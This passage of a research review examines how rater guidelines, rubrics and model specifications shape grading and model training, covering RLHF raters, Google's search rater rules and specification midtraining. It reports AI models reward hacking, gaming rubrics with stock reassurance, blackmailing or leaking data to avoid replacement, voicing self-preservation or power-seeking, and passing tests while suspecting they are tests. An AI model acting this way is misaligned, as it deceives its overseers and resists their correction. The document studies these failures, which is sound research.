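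Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious faults in how that model was trained. The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model never saw the stories at all. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the obvious alternative was to learn to sound correct. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The cuts may not fully explain the reward hacking, because it did not return when they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, even though accuracy stayed near chance.

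The correction leaves little support for the claim that ordinary feedback training teaches models to mislead people, but it does not change what the raters did. Many accepted fabricated evidence even though they had the story in front of them and a financial incentive to be right. The stories were too long to read properly in three minutes.

### Newer tests of what sways people

Some later results suggest that people are harder to sway than the models used in their place. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. They chose the flattering version about half the time, showing no overall preference, while language-model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time. Across the five features, stronger exaggeration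 correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

Lists were an exception, as people and reward models mostly agreed in favouring them. In a sample of the human choices used to train those reward models, people picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was structured. These were ordinary answers, so the structured ones may also have been better in other ways.

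The result for flattery is surprising because earlier work, cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), found that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of what people preferred. The flattery in the rewritten answers may have been too obvious. One example began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" and then praised the "insightful question". Readers could dislike that and still favour an answer that quietly agrees with them, but the experiment didn't test subtler flattery.

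Raters' judgments can also depend on whether they read or hear an answer. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), raters who listened to answers were less sensitive to length than raters who read the same answers. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the answers' content or from a list of rating criteria.

### Crowd workers, trained raters and experts

The studies of tone and persuasion mostly used people with little training in the guidelines. Written instructions seem to control crowd workers' ratings less than those of any other group. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) had 468 crowd workers judge 900 chatbot answers, using materials as close as possible to those given to o3, a language-model judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a typical worker scored only 0.320 against the average of the other workers, while o3 scored 0.583 against the workers' average.

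One reason may be that crowd workers skip the instructions. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) cites earlier research showing that people doing small paid tasks tend not to read complex guidelines, so adding detail doesn't make their ratings more reliable. This doesn't contradict the hate-speech experiment, in which detailed guidelines raised agreement sharply, because guidelines can still work well for people who read them.

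Recruiting crowd workers who call themselves experts may not improve accuracy. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether the word "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who claimed expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, other crowd workers 69.0%, and a group of local students 80.8%. The researchers suspect the recruitment platform had not made clear what kind of expertise they meant.

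Trained raters follow written instructions much more closely. For *Play Favorites* (2025), an in-house team learned evaluation guidelines and then rated answers on several qualities. Anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks was removed. A more experienced team rated 210 of the same answers, and the in-house ratings matched theirs 91% of the time on average and at least 84% on every quality. However, the experienced team had trained on the same guidelines, so a mistake that the guidelines encouraged would have counted as correct.

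Good guidelines can't give raters knowledge they lack. The data workers in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) had detailed instructions, with examples, for rating healthcare chatbots' answers. They felt confident judging clarity, relevance and conciseness but found accuracy hard to judge. Raters' attitudes can also affect their judgments, even when a task has right answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked an AI system's suggested entries for tables of emissions data, and how they handled the suggestions depended partly on how they felt about AI.

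Even experts apply some criteria inconsistently. Kumar and colleagues had three communication experts rate 200 supportive conversations on 21 items from four written frameworks. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.84 across items, with a median of 0.58. They agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77) or explored the other person's experiences (0.76), since both are visible in the words. Agreement was only 0.29 on whether the reply communicated an understanding of those experiences. A language model tended to match the experts more closely on items where the experts agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.67). That relationship was weak for crowd workers (0.17).

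### When lawyers put the rubric aside

Following a rubric can also stop experts from using what they know. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practising lawyers and 30 realistic legal tasks. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, was instructed to write excellent, good or intermediate answers. For some tasks, the lawyers scored the answers against a rubric that other legal experts had written. For the rest, they compared two answers and chose the better one.

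Direct comparisons matched the intended order of quality much more closely than rubric scores did. Pooled across lawyers, the rank correlation with that order was 0.908 for direct comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores. The difference was smaller for individual judgements, where the better answer won 66.9% of direct comparisons and 54.2% of comparisons between rubric scores. Direct comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, and scoring with the rubric took 4.7. The rubric probably did poorly in part because about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria ended in ties.

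The lawyers judged better without the rubric, but the better answers were usually also longer, so length may have helped them. To test this, the researchers had lawyers judge 300 more pairs with the length difference reversed. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share held for every pair, the lawyers' rate without help from length would be about 56%, hardly better than the rubric's 54%. Yang and colleagues point out that careful legal work often needs more space, so this isn't necessarily a bias. A policy trained on such choices would still learn to favor longer answers. The advantage of comparing answers directly held across levels of experience, though it was smallest for the most senior lawyers.

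### Where the rulebook predicts the rating

A rulebook should predict ratings well when trained people apply detailed rules to things they can see in the text. The in-house team in *Play Favorites* is the clearest example, and expert ratings of visible features such as practical advice are nearly as clear an example. To score well with these raters, a policy would mainly need to learn the rules.

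General persuadability probably predicts ratings better than the written rules do when crowd workers have only a brief definition, or when anyone must judge truth quickly without being able to check it. Experts are an intermediate case. The written criteria predict their ratings when the text contains the evidence, but they rate overall quality by professional judgement, which length may also influence. None of these studies compared how well the written rules and general persuadability predict the same person's ratings, so this ordering is inferred from separate experiments.

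The same rater can also follow the instructions predictably on one criterion and be open to persuasion on another. A trained rater may count paragraphs exactly as instructed but accept a confident false claim, because the instruction to penalise false claims doesn't specify which claims are false.

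## Google's public guidelines for search raters

Google's search raters follow detailed written rules, which Google has published in full since 2015. Website owners make money from search visitors, so they have a reason to study the rules and imitate the pages that Google tells raters to favour. Search is therefore a long-running, though imperfect, example of how people respond to public rules.

### What the raters do

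According to Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026), Google counted about 16,000 raters in November 2023, some 7,000 of them in North America, all working for outside contractors. Raters have to study the guidelines and take a test before they start.

In a typical task, a rater sees a search query and a result and gives two ratings. The Page Quality rating, from Lowest to Highest, reflects how well the page achieves its purpose. A page that exists to deceive or harm people gets Lowest, whatever its other merits. The Needs Met rating, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets, reflects how well the result serves the person who searched. An excellent page about the history of Paris would get a low Needs Met rating if the person wanted tomorrow's weather there.

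Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) instructs raters to set aside their own opinions, religious beliefs and political views, and to represent the people of their region. Röttger and colleagues call this approach prescriptive annotation. The same passage also tells raters to use their best judgment, which still leaves them a lot to decide for themselves.

### Experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust

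Page Quality depends heavily on experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, which Google abbreviates to E-E-A-T. Experience means first-hand knowledge of the topic, such as having used the product under review. Expertise means knowledge or skill. Google contrasts rewiring advice from an electrician with the same advice from a lover of antique homes who knows nothing about wiring. Authoritativeness means being a recognised source on the topic, such as a government's page on renewing a passport.

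Trust is the most important of the E-E-A-T criteria, and it means that the page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable. An untrustworthy page has low E-E-A-T however expert its creator is. Google gives the example of a financial scam by a highly experienced scammer.

The standard is highest for topics that could affect people's health, money or safety, or society at large, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life". Even on these topics, experience can be enough for a high rating, as in a forum where people describe coping with liver cancer treatment, but information about treatment options and life expectancy should come from experts.

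Raters can draw on what a site claims about itself, what is visible on the page, and what other people say about the site. The site's owner controls most of the first two, so Google requires raters to research a site's reputation in every Page Quality task. It suggests searching for a company's name while excluding the company's own pages, and warns raters to be sceptical of what sites say about themselves.

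### Publication and revisions

Google did not set out to publish the guidelines. Copies leaked several times before it released even a summary, and it has revised the full text repeatedly since then. The dates below come from Rijo:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2008, 2011, 2012 | Copies leak |
| 2013 | Google publishes a 43-page summary of the 161-page text |
| 19 November 2015 | Google publishes the full guidelines (160 pages) |
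| July 2018 | A rewrite bases much of the text on expertise, authoritativeness and trust |
| 15 December 2022 | Google adds experience to the list |
| 5 March 2024 | Significant factual errors become a sign of an untrustworthy page |
| 23 January 2025 | New material on spam and AI-generated content (181 pages) |
| 11 September 2025 | Examples for rating AI-written summaries in search results (182 pages) |

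The September 2025 edition is the current one. Expertise, authoritativeness and trust first appeared in 2013 or 2014, though accounts differ.

Google says on its blog that some revisions to the guidelines address problems in search and others clarify concepts that raters find difficult. In 2017, for instance, it added examples of hoaxes and misleading pages. In 2020 it explained how to tell whether a dictionary or encyclopedia entry would be useful for a query. Each edition ends with a log of changes, so site owners can see what Google has started to look for.

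### How ratings reach the rankings

Google has long maintained that ratings do not directly affect where a page appears. A Google help page, which Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Clarify E-E-A-T & Quality Rater Guidelines Documentation* (2024) quotes, states that "rater data is not used directly in our ranking algorithms" and compares the ratings to feedback cards from diners in a restaurant. Google describes the ratings mainly as a way to test changes. In a side-by-side test, a rater compares results from the current search system and a proposed version. In 2023, Google ran 124,942 of these tests and made 4,781 changes to search.

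Evidence from the antitrust case *United States v. Google* shows that Google also uses the ratings as data for its search models. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes two such models, RankEmbed and its successor RankEmbedBERT, which can find suitable pages even when a query lacks the right words. Their two main sources of data are a portion of 70 days of search logs and scores from human raters. The court drew on trial testimony, including that of Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of search.

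Other parts of the ranking system appear to have learned from raters too. *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), given for the government, lists five more, adapted from an exhibit that Google's own expert had discussed in court. Two of them, RankBrain and DeepRank, are language-based models that Google fine-tuned on rater scores. Navboost, also on the list, relies on records of what users click, but Google chose some of its settings by trying to maximise the raters' scores. In interview notes released by the US Department of Justice, a Google engineer described a similar method for most ranking signals, in which engineers fitted a regression to data such as page content, clicks and raters' labels.

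An example helps reconcile these accounts. Suppose a rater gives a high score to a clinic's page about chest pain. The score doesn't directly move that page up the results, and Google points out that people could never rate every page on the web. But a model trained on many such scores can learn what highly rated pages have in common, then rank the clinic's page and millions of others that no rater has seen. A reward model in RLHF generalises from people's choices in much the same way.

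So Google is right that no single rating directly changes a page's ranking. Its guidelines even mention the second use, stating that ratings help to improve search engines "by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results". The help page's statement is harder to defend, because it is accurate only if "directly" means that the finished system doesn't look up ratings when someone searches, and many site owners must have understood it to mean more than that.

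The court did not state how much weight the models give the ratings relative to the search logs. It also treated the ratings as a general measure of the quality of search results, without separating out E-E-A-T. The case therefore provides no evidence that any ranking model learned to favor pages by credible authors in particular.

### Teaching to the test

Google also combines raters' scores into a measure called Information Satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 100. To explain the scale, Nayak told the court that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the score by about half a point.

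Google's expert used Information Satisfaction to compare Google's results with those of Microsoft's Bing. Oard objected that Google had trained parts of its system to do well on it and Bing had not, so the measured gap would exaggerate the real one. He called this "teaching to the test". The HealthBench results of Gunjal and colleagues raised a similar problem. Oard was arguing one side of a lawsuit, and he did not quantify the effect in his public slides.

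The slides also quote internal Google documents on what raters miss. Raters may not understand technical queries, can't accurately judge how popular something is, and tend to undervalue recent pages when a query calls for them. One document from 2021 describes the score as only "an approximation of user utility". Google checks the score against other evidence, including experiments on live traffic, and it ran 16,871 of these experiments in 2023. A page that looks good to raters could therefore still do badly if users ignored it.

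### From credible authors to invented ones

Google wants raters to consider who created a page because readers are usually better off with advice from someone who knows the subject. For professionals, raters can count degrees, citations, expert co-authors and sometimes employment history as evidence of a good reputation. They can start by looking at the creator's profile page.

Search marketers turned this into a list of things to add to a page, including author biographies, contact details and a line stating that an expert has reviewed the article. Ryan Jones, a marketer and former Google rater, describes the list in Search Engine Land's *Debunking common Google E-E-A-T misconceptions*. Author biographies are useful to readers when they are honest, but someone can make one up in a few minutes.

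According to Jones, spammers began inventing authors and expert reviews for AI-generated articles as soon as marketers started saying that pages needed author profiles. Ann Smarty reports in Practical Ecommerce's *Google’s EEAT Done Right* that she saw fake authors, biographies and experience when many firms were advertising "EEAT optimization". Both have inside knowledge of the trade, but neither names a site that did this or estimates how common it is.

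Google responded in its January 2025 revision by telling raters to give the lowest rating to pages with invented creator profiles, such as an AI-generated portrait above an AI-generated article presented as a human's work. Pages with false credentials also get the lowest rating, for example when a creator wrongly claims to be a medical professional. He et al. similarly added a rubric criterion against self-praise. Google doesn't expect its list of deceptive practices to be complete, and warns raters that "deceptive websites continue to evolve".

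The new instruction helps only if raters can recognise an invented author, and they have limited time for each task. A fictional surgeon should be fairly easy to expose, because a real one normally has an employer, colleagues and perhaps publications. A fictional home cook is much harder to expose, because many ordinary people have no public reputation and Google tells raters not to hold this against someone who posts in a personal capacity. A spammer who had read the guidelines closely might therefore invent a home cook rather than a surgeon.

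### Whether the imitation worked

Jones thinks author biographies don't improve a page's ranking. Websites present author information in so many ways that software would struggle to extract it reliably, and Google would be unwise to trust a site's description of itself. He guesses that Google recognises authority from links and patterns in what large numbers of users click. Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for search, also said in February 2024 that E-E-A-T was not a score or a ranking factor.

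But the court record contradicts Jones's claim that raters don't train the ranking algorithm. If raters tended to give higher scores to pages with biographies, a model trained on those scores could learn to favour such pages without anyone at Google intending it. Nobody has shown that this happened, but Sullivan's denial doesn't rule it out, because a model can respond to a feature that has no score of its own.

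The evidence shows that people imitated the signs of quality, but not that this raised their rankings. Demand for "EEAT optimization" is weak evidence that it works, since marketers can sell the service either way. Smarty notes that many marketers promised it would reverse losses from one of Google's ranking changes, although Google had never offered such a remedy. A better test would be to add biographies to a random half of a large set of similar pages and compare how the two halves ranked afterwards.

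Google tells people who treat the guidelines as a recipe that the guidelines describe desirable pages, not how its software finds them. John Mueller of Google wrote in May 2026 that they are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Search Quality Raters Guidelines Not A Guide For Search Rankings* (2026), which reported the remark, added that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank.

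Google's help page suggests that site owners use the guidelines to assess their own content. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* that Google has since added an explanation of how raters review a page's main content. The advice is consistent with Mueller's remark, but site owners can't see the ranking software and have few other official descriptions of what Google wants. Zyppy's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*, by a search marketer who took a job as a rater, confirms that the industry often searches the guidelines for hints about ranking factors.

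### Site owners and trained models

A site owner gets much poorer feedback than a model in training, which receives a score for every answer. An owner who adds a biography to a page never sees a rater's score, only the page's rank, which also depends on rival pages, links, users' behaviour and the thousands of changes Google makes each year.

Site owners have only the guidelines and a slowly changing rank to go on, so they act mostly on what they believe Google rewards. The practice of inventing biographies can spread for years because marketers recommend it, even if it has never improved a site's rank. In reinforcement learning, the scores do not reinforce a useless habit for long. A policy can also find a shortcut that no document mentions, which a site owner would struggle to do.

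For these reasons, the search case is weak evidence of how far a model would exploit a rulebook under direct training. It is closer to the case of a model that has been given information about its graders but not yet any scores from them. Some site owners in that position improved their pages, while others added a fictitious doctor to theirs.

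## Model specifications as grading standards

Website owners can read Google's guidelines but never see a rater's score, whereas an AI developer can give a model both the document and the scores. If the developer uses a specification only as a grading standard, a grader applies it to the model's answers, and the model may never be given the text. The developer can also use it as teaching material by putting the text, or documents about it, into the training data. A model trained only on scores learns to produce whatever the grader accepts, as in the rubric experiments. A model trained on the document may come to act on it, or may only learn what its developer wants to see.

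### How OpenAI and Anthropic use their documents

OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it trains its models toward the Model Spec and evaluates them against it. The Spec describes the behaviour the company wants but not how to produce it. Some of its rules are hard limits, and others are defaults that users and developers can change. It also includes sample answers labelled as compliant or as violations. In one sample, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer provides the plan, and the violation first raises ethical questions about starting such a company.

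A grader can use samples like these directly. OpenAI also wants rules precise enough that one person can write an answer and another can tell whether it follows them. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public version may leave out some details but is fully consistent with the behaviour the company intends.

OpenAI usually writes the Spec for models up to three months ahead of the current ones, so it doesn't expect full compliance. On its test scenarios, OpenAI measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A small part of the improvement over GPT-4o comes from judging an old model by newer rules. In an August 2026 revision, OpenAI removed outdated guidance for models that predate reasoning and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

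One reason OpenAI gives for imperfect compliance is that a model can produce the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. A compliance rate can't rule this out because it measures only the answers.

Anthropic uses its constitution for both purposes. Besides the teaching documents and rankings described earlier, Claude writes conversations where the constitution might be relevant and answers that fit it. Neither company's account states how much of the reward depends on its document, so outsiders can't tell how strongly training pushes a model towards the document's wording.

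### From principles to preferences

Anthropic's current practice grew out of a method its researchers published before the first Claude models. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 short principles, which they describe as fairly ad hoc, and had a language model apply them.

In the first stage, a model answered prompts that invited harm, criticised its own answer in the light of a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then finetuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model produced two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model saw the conversation, one principle and both answers, labelled A and B, and had to choose. The researchers took the probabilities it gave to the two letters and turned them into a preference:

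$$p_A = \frac{P(A)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is a 75% preference for A. The researchers made 182,831 such comparisons for harmlessness and added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a preference model on all of them, then used its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. The preference model receives only the conversation and the answer. It can learn what the principles favoured only from the labels, and the policy can learn this only from the scores.

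Crowd workers judged the resulting model more harmless than models trained on human labels alone, and it was much less evasive. The earlier assistant often answered sensitive questions with lines such as "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content", probably because workers had been choosing the more harmless answer, and a refusal does no harm. For the new comparisons, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one, so the change in instructions may explain part of the older model's disadvantage.

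### "You are valid, valued, and cared for"

The new model developed its own stock phrases when it was trained too much. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, it condemned them, offered to listen if the user was struggling with such questions, and ended with "You are valid, valued, and cared for." It told someone who had asked about white superiority that they were "valued and worthy exactly as you are". Other answers were too harsh. Bai and colleagues describe these problems as an example of Goodhart's law.

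They did not trace the reassurance to a particular principle, but the method suggests how it could arise. Suppose the principle is to choose the answer that shows more care for the person. Both answers condemn terrorism in similar words, but one also ends with the reassurance. That extra sentence is the only difference that bears on care, and it states care outright, so the feedback model's label favors that answer.

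The preference model then learns from many such pairs without the principles, and can come to score the sentence highly after any troubling question. The policy can easily add the sentence, because it fits almost any prompt and requires no understanding of the person. A student writing an essay on political violence gains nothing from it, but a comparison based on care gives no reason to penalise it. The presence-based criteria in the medical rubrics had the same weakness.

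Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage over-reactive or accusatory answers. They also drew one of the 16 principles at random for each comparison, which made the preference model's scores more robust than using the same principle throughout. A phrase that raises an answer's score from the feedback model under a principle about care may not raise it under one about toxicity.

They also limited how certain the labels could be. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its preferences came out close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore clamped these labels to between 40% and 60%. Under the usual training objective for preference models, the gap between two answers' scores moves towards the log-odds of the label:

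$$s_A - s_B = \ln\frac{p_A}{1 - p_A}$$

A 99% preference for A corresponds to a reward gap of about 4.6, and a 60% preference to a gap of about 0.4. Clamping thus reduces the extra reward an answer can get for a feature such as a reassuring last line. When the feedback model chose without reasoning first, its labels were already less certain. Using those labels directly worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1.

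The evidence that these repairs worked is mostly impressionistic. Bai and colleagues report that the answers seemed more varied and better, but they did not count how often the stock phrases appeared before and after each change.

### One broad principle or many specific ones

If a policy can exploit the wording of a principle, a developer might write more principles, or try to replace them all with one that is too general to exploit. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) compared these approaches in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They wrote four principles for each of five unwanted traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and trained a preference model on the resulting labels. They trained another preference model using only the principle of doing what was best for humanity.

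The broad guidance worked surprisingly well. At 175 billion parameters, the preference model trained on it was only slightly worse at discouraging the five traits than the one trained to target them. It also detected ordinary harmful answers better than a preference model trained on human labels. Crowd workers found a policy trained using the broad-guidance preference model almost as helpful and harmless as one trained with principles about specific harms, and the broad-guidance policy expressed less desire for power. Smaller models could not recognise many of the traits, so the result depended on scale.

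These tests measured what models said about themselves. A typical item asked whether the model would agree that it should steer politics and the economy to suit its own goals, and "no" was the harmless answer. A model could satisfy a principle against expressing a desire for power by learning to deny having that desire. Kundu and colleagues say they studied only stated desires and make no claim about real ones.

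A specific principle names the behaviour that earns credit, so a model can earn it by producing that behaviour alone. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the rubric criterion about seeing a doctor. If Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't serve the person, it might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs of the person". Claude would then have learned to protect itself, even though every answer followed the rule.

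A broad principle gives a policy no particular behaviour to copy, but the grader has to supply the missing detail. If the grader associates benevolence with warm or high-minded language, the policy can score well by using that language. People would also find this failure harder to identify, because "best for humanity" gives them little to check an answer against. Kundu and colleagues add that a very short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. They conclude that both broad and specific principles are useful, since specific ones still gave finer control over particular harms.

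OpenAI makes a similar argument for detail. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", it argues, people would have no text to debate and the model would decide for itself which content to refuse. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced a list of standalone principles with a long document in which it explains its reasons and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Askell and colleagues grant that clear rules make violations easier to spot and models harder to manipulate, but they expect explained values to carry over better to unforeseen situations.

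Like Bai and colleagues' rewritten principles, both documents also include passages meant to mark where a virtue becomes excessive. The Model Spec calls for warmth but rules out white lies, and in its tobacco example, unrequested moralising counts as a violation. A grader who applied these passages properly would have reason to mark down empty reassurance.

### Teaching the specification first

Another remedy is to teach the model what the specification means before rewarding any behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a stage between pretraining and finetuning. In this stage, the model is trained on varied, generated documents that discuss a specification and the reasons behind it, as if they were ordinary text. This is a form of synthetic document finetuning, which means further training on invented documents that treat a chosen claim as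 true. Finetuning on conversations then teaches the model how to behave.

In their simplest experiment, they wrote two specifications that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One reason was a liking for affordable things, and the other was a liking for American things. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different specification, then finetuned both identically on conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability documents then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the conversations showed these values less strongly.

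The finetuning examples were consistent with either value, so the documents must have caused the difference. Li and colleagues ran the experiment with four random seeds, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

They then tested agentic misalignment, in which a model working on its own takes harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. In the tests, the model handles a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential information. The specification discussed how fear of termination can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The finetuning used only simple conversations with a single exchange.

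| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68% | 54% |
| Finetuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Specification documents, then finetuning | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the finetuning alone came close to this result. With the documents, models needed 10 to 60 times less finetuning to reach a given result, depending on the model and the kind of finetuning. But with enough finetuning on written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents. Both versions were then near zero, so a harder test might still show a difference between them.

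This is the strongest evidence that knowing a specification can improve a model's conduct. The test scenarios looked nothing like the finetuning conversations, and good conduct meant accepting replacement. But the specification dealt directly with self-preservation, so the results show that the lesson transferred to a new setting. They are weaker evidence about problems that a specification never discusses.

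Li and colleagues also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third divided them into many more detailed rules. Models taught only the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions, which the researchers call policy misuse. In Qwen2.5-32B, policy misuse fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. In Qwen3-32B, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with extra rules. Policy misuse resembles rubric gaming because the model appeals to a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Explaining the purpose seems to make this harder, at least when the model writes out its reasoning.

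### The same method on production models

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods on Claude models at Anthropic. Training on documents about the constitution, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well, cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many only described difficult conversations with users.

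Kutasov and colleagues finetuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like those used to test it for misconduct. The model declined to do harm in every example, but its rate of misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the model reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a dataset about a tenth of the size, in which the model advised users facing ethical dilemmas, worked equally well on these tests and better on a broader assessment. The researchers therefore consider training on test-like scenarios risky, since it can stop a model from failing the tests without correcting much of the underlying problem.

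A team at Google DeepMind adapted the method of Li and colleagues to Gemini 3 Flash. They report that finetuning on conversations instilled the chosen traits robustly, including in unfamiliar situations. Because the team credits the conversations, this result is stronger evidence for the combined recipe than for the documents.

### OpenAI's negative result

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) gives reason for doubt. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the aligned action. They trained a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that misbehave, and a third on neither set. All three then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

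On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked as expected. On most chat tests, including one for compliance with the Model Spec, the copy trained on good examples scored about the same as the copy trained on bad ones. When the three copies worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average. On a benchmark of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. The researchers suggest that either set of documents might make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model.

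The models in OpenAI's study read fiction and reports about various AIs, whereas Li and colleagues' documents described a specification for the model in training. OpenAI also did no finetuning afterwards to show the model how to act on what it had read. In Li and colleagues' experiments, too, documents had far less effect without such finetuning than with it. A shortage of text is a less likely explanation, because OpenAI used about eight times as many tokens as Li and colleagues used in their scaling tests.

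The contrast with Anthropic's stories is harder to explain, because those stories reduced misconduct after only generic finetuning. Later rewards may partly explain it. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their training tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct solutions and did little to reinforce any values the model had picked up. The exception among OpenAI's results also fits better than it first seems to, because the copy trained on good examples did behave better on a blackmail test than the copy trained on bad ones.

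### Knowing the content and caring about it

A model that cared about its specification would behave much like a model that had only learned what its developer rewards. Either would extend a preference for cheap cheese to cheap transport, whether it had adopted the value or worked out what the trainers wanted. The cheese experiment shows that documents can determine which lesson a model draws from its training, but it doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

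The blackmail and email tests are more demanding because the model has to give something up to behave well. But a model that suspected it was being tested would still have a reason to behave. Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the models could not have read about them, though they might still have recognized them as artificial. OpenAI did not control for whether models suspected a test, and it notes that such documents could make a model better at noticing tests instead of better behaved.

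Kutasov and colleagues looked for signs that their models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that could answer more factual questions about it also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often, which suggests that the knowledge had some effect on their behaviour. But models, even Claude Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. A model can evidently describe its intended character without fully adopting that character's views.

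Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, came closest to separating knowledge from conduct. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which never mentions cost and ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest runs that year. They trained others on documents about clerks who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 example assignments. In one version, both motives led to the same choice in every example. In another, 164 of the examples, or 2%, favoured the motive that the model's documents had not described.

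| Documents the model read | Follows that motive after neutral examples | Follows that motive after 2% contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The figures come from new cases in which the two motives conflicted. They are for GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters that had been trained on 190 million tokens of documents. After the contrary examples, the charter-trained model still knew the charter's clauses, recited them and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change in its conduct.

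Reward-based training also weakened the documents' influence. In another model, Gemma-4-26B, reading about the charter raised the share of charter-following choices by 34% after training on supervised examples. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gain was only 8%, although the rewarded choices fitted both motives equally well. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but chose the cheaper crew anyway. Baines and colleagues can't say whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

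The charter's rules are arbitrary, and further training may remove them more easily than it would remove honesty or a refusal to blackmail. Most conditions also had only one training run. Still, 2% is a small amount of contrary evidence. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge wrongly credited about 20% of science criteria, and such a judge would make these errors throughout the training of a policy that had already learned a specification. The comparison is only suggestive, because Baines and colleagues used contrary examples, which a model imitates, rather than mistaken rewards.

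The result shows that a model can know a document, and endorse it when asked, without acting on it. It doesn't show that the model was attending to a grader, because the contrary examples trained it on a different motive and didn't include any information about who would score the answers. To find out whether a model cares about the specification or the score, an experimenter would have to tell it that its grader and its developer want different things, and see which it follows.

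## How documents about graders change a model's behaviour

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published an experiment of this kind in July 2026. They used training documents to teach copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. In each case, the developer or the users wanted the reverse of what the copy believed the grader rewarded, and the researchers checked whose wishes it followed. The prompt did not mention these beliefs, so the copies had to recall them while working on something else.

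### Acting on facts that the prompt leaves out

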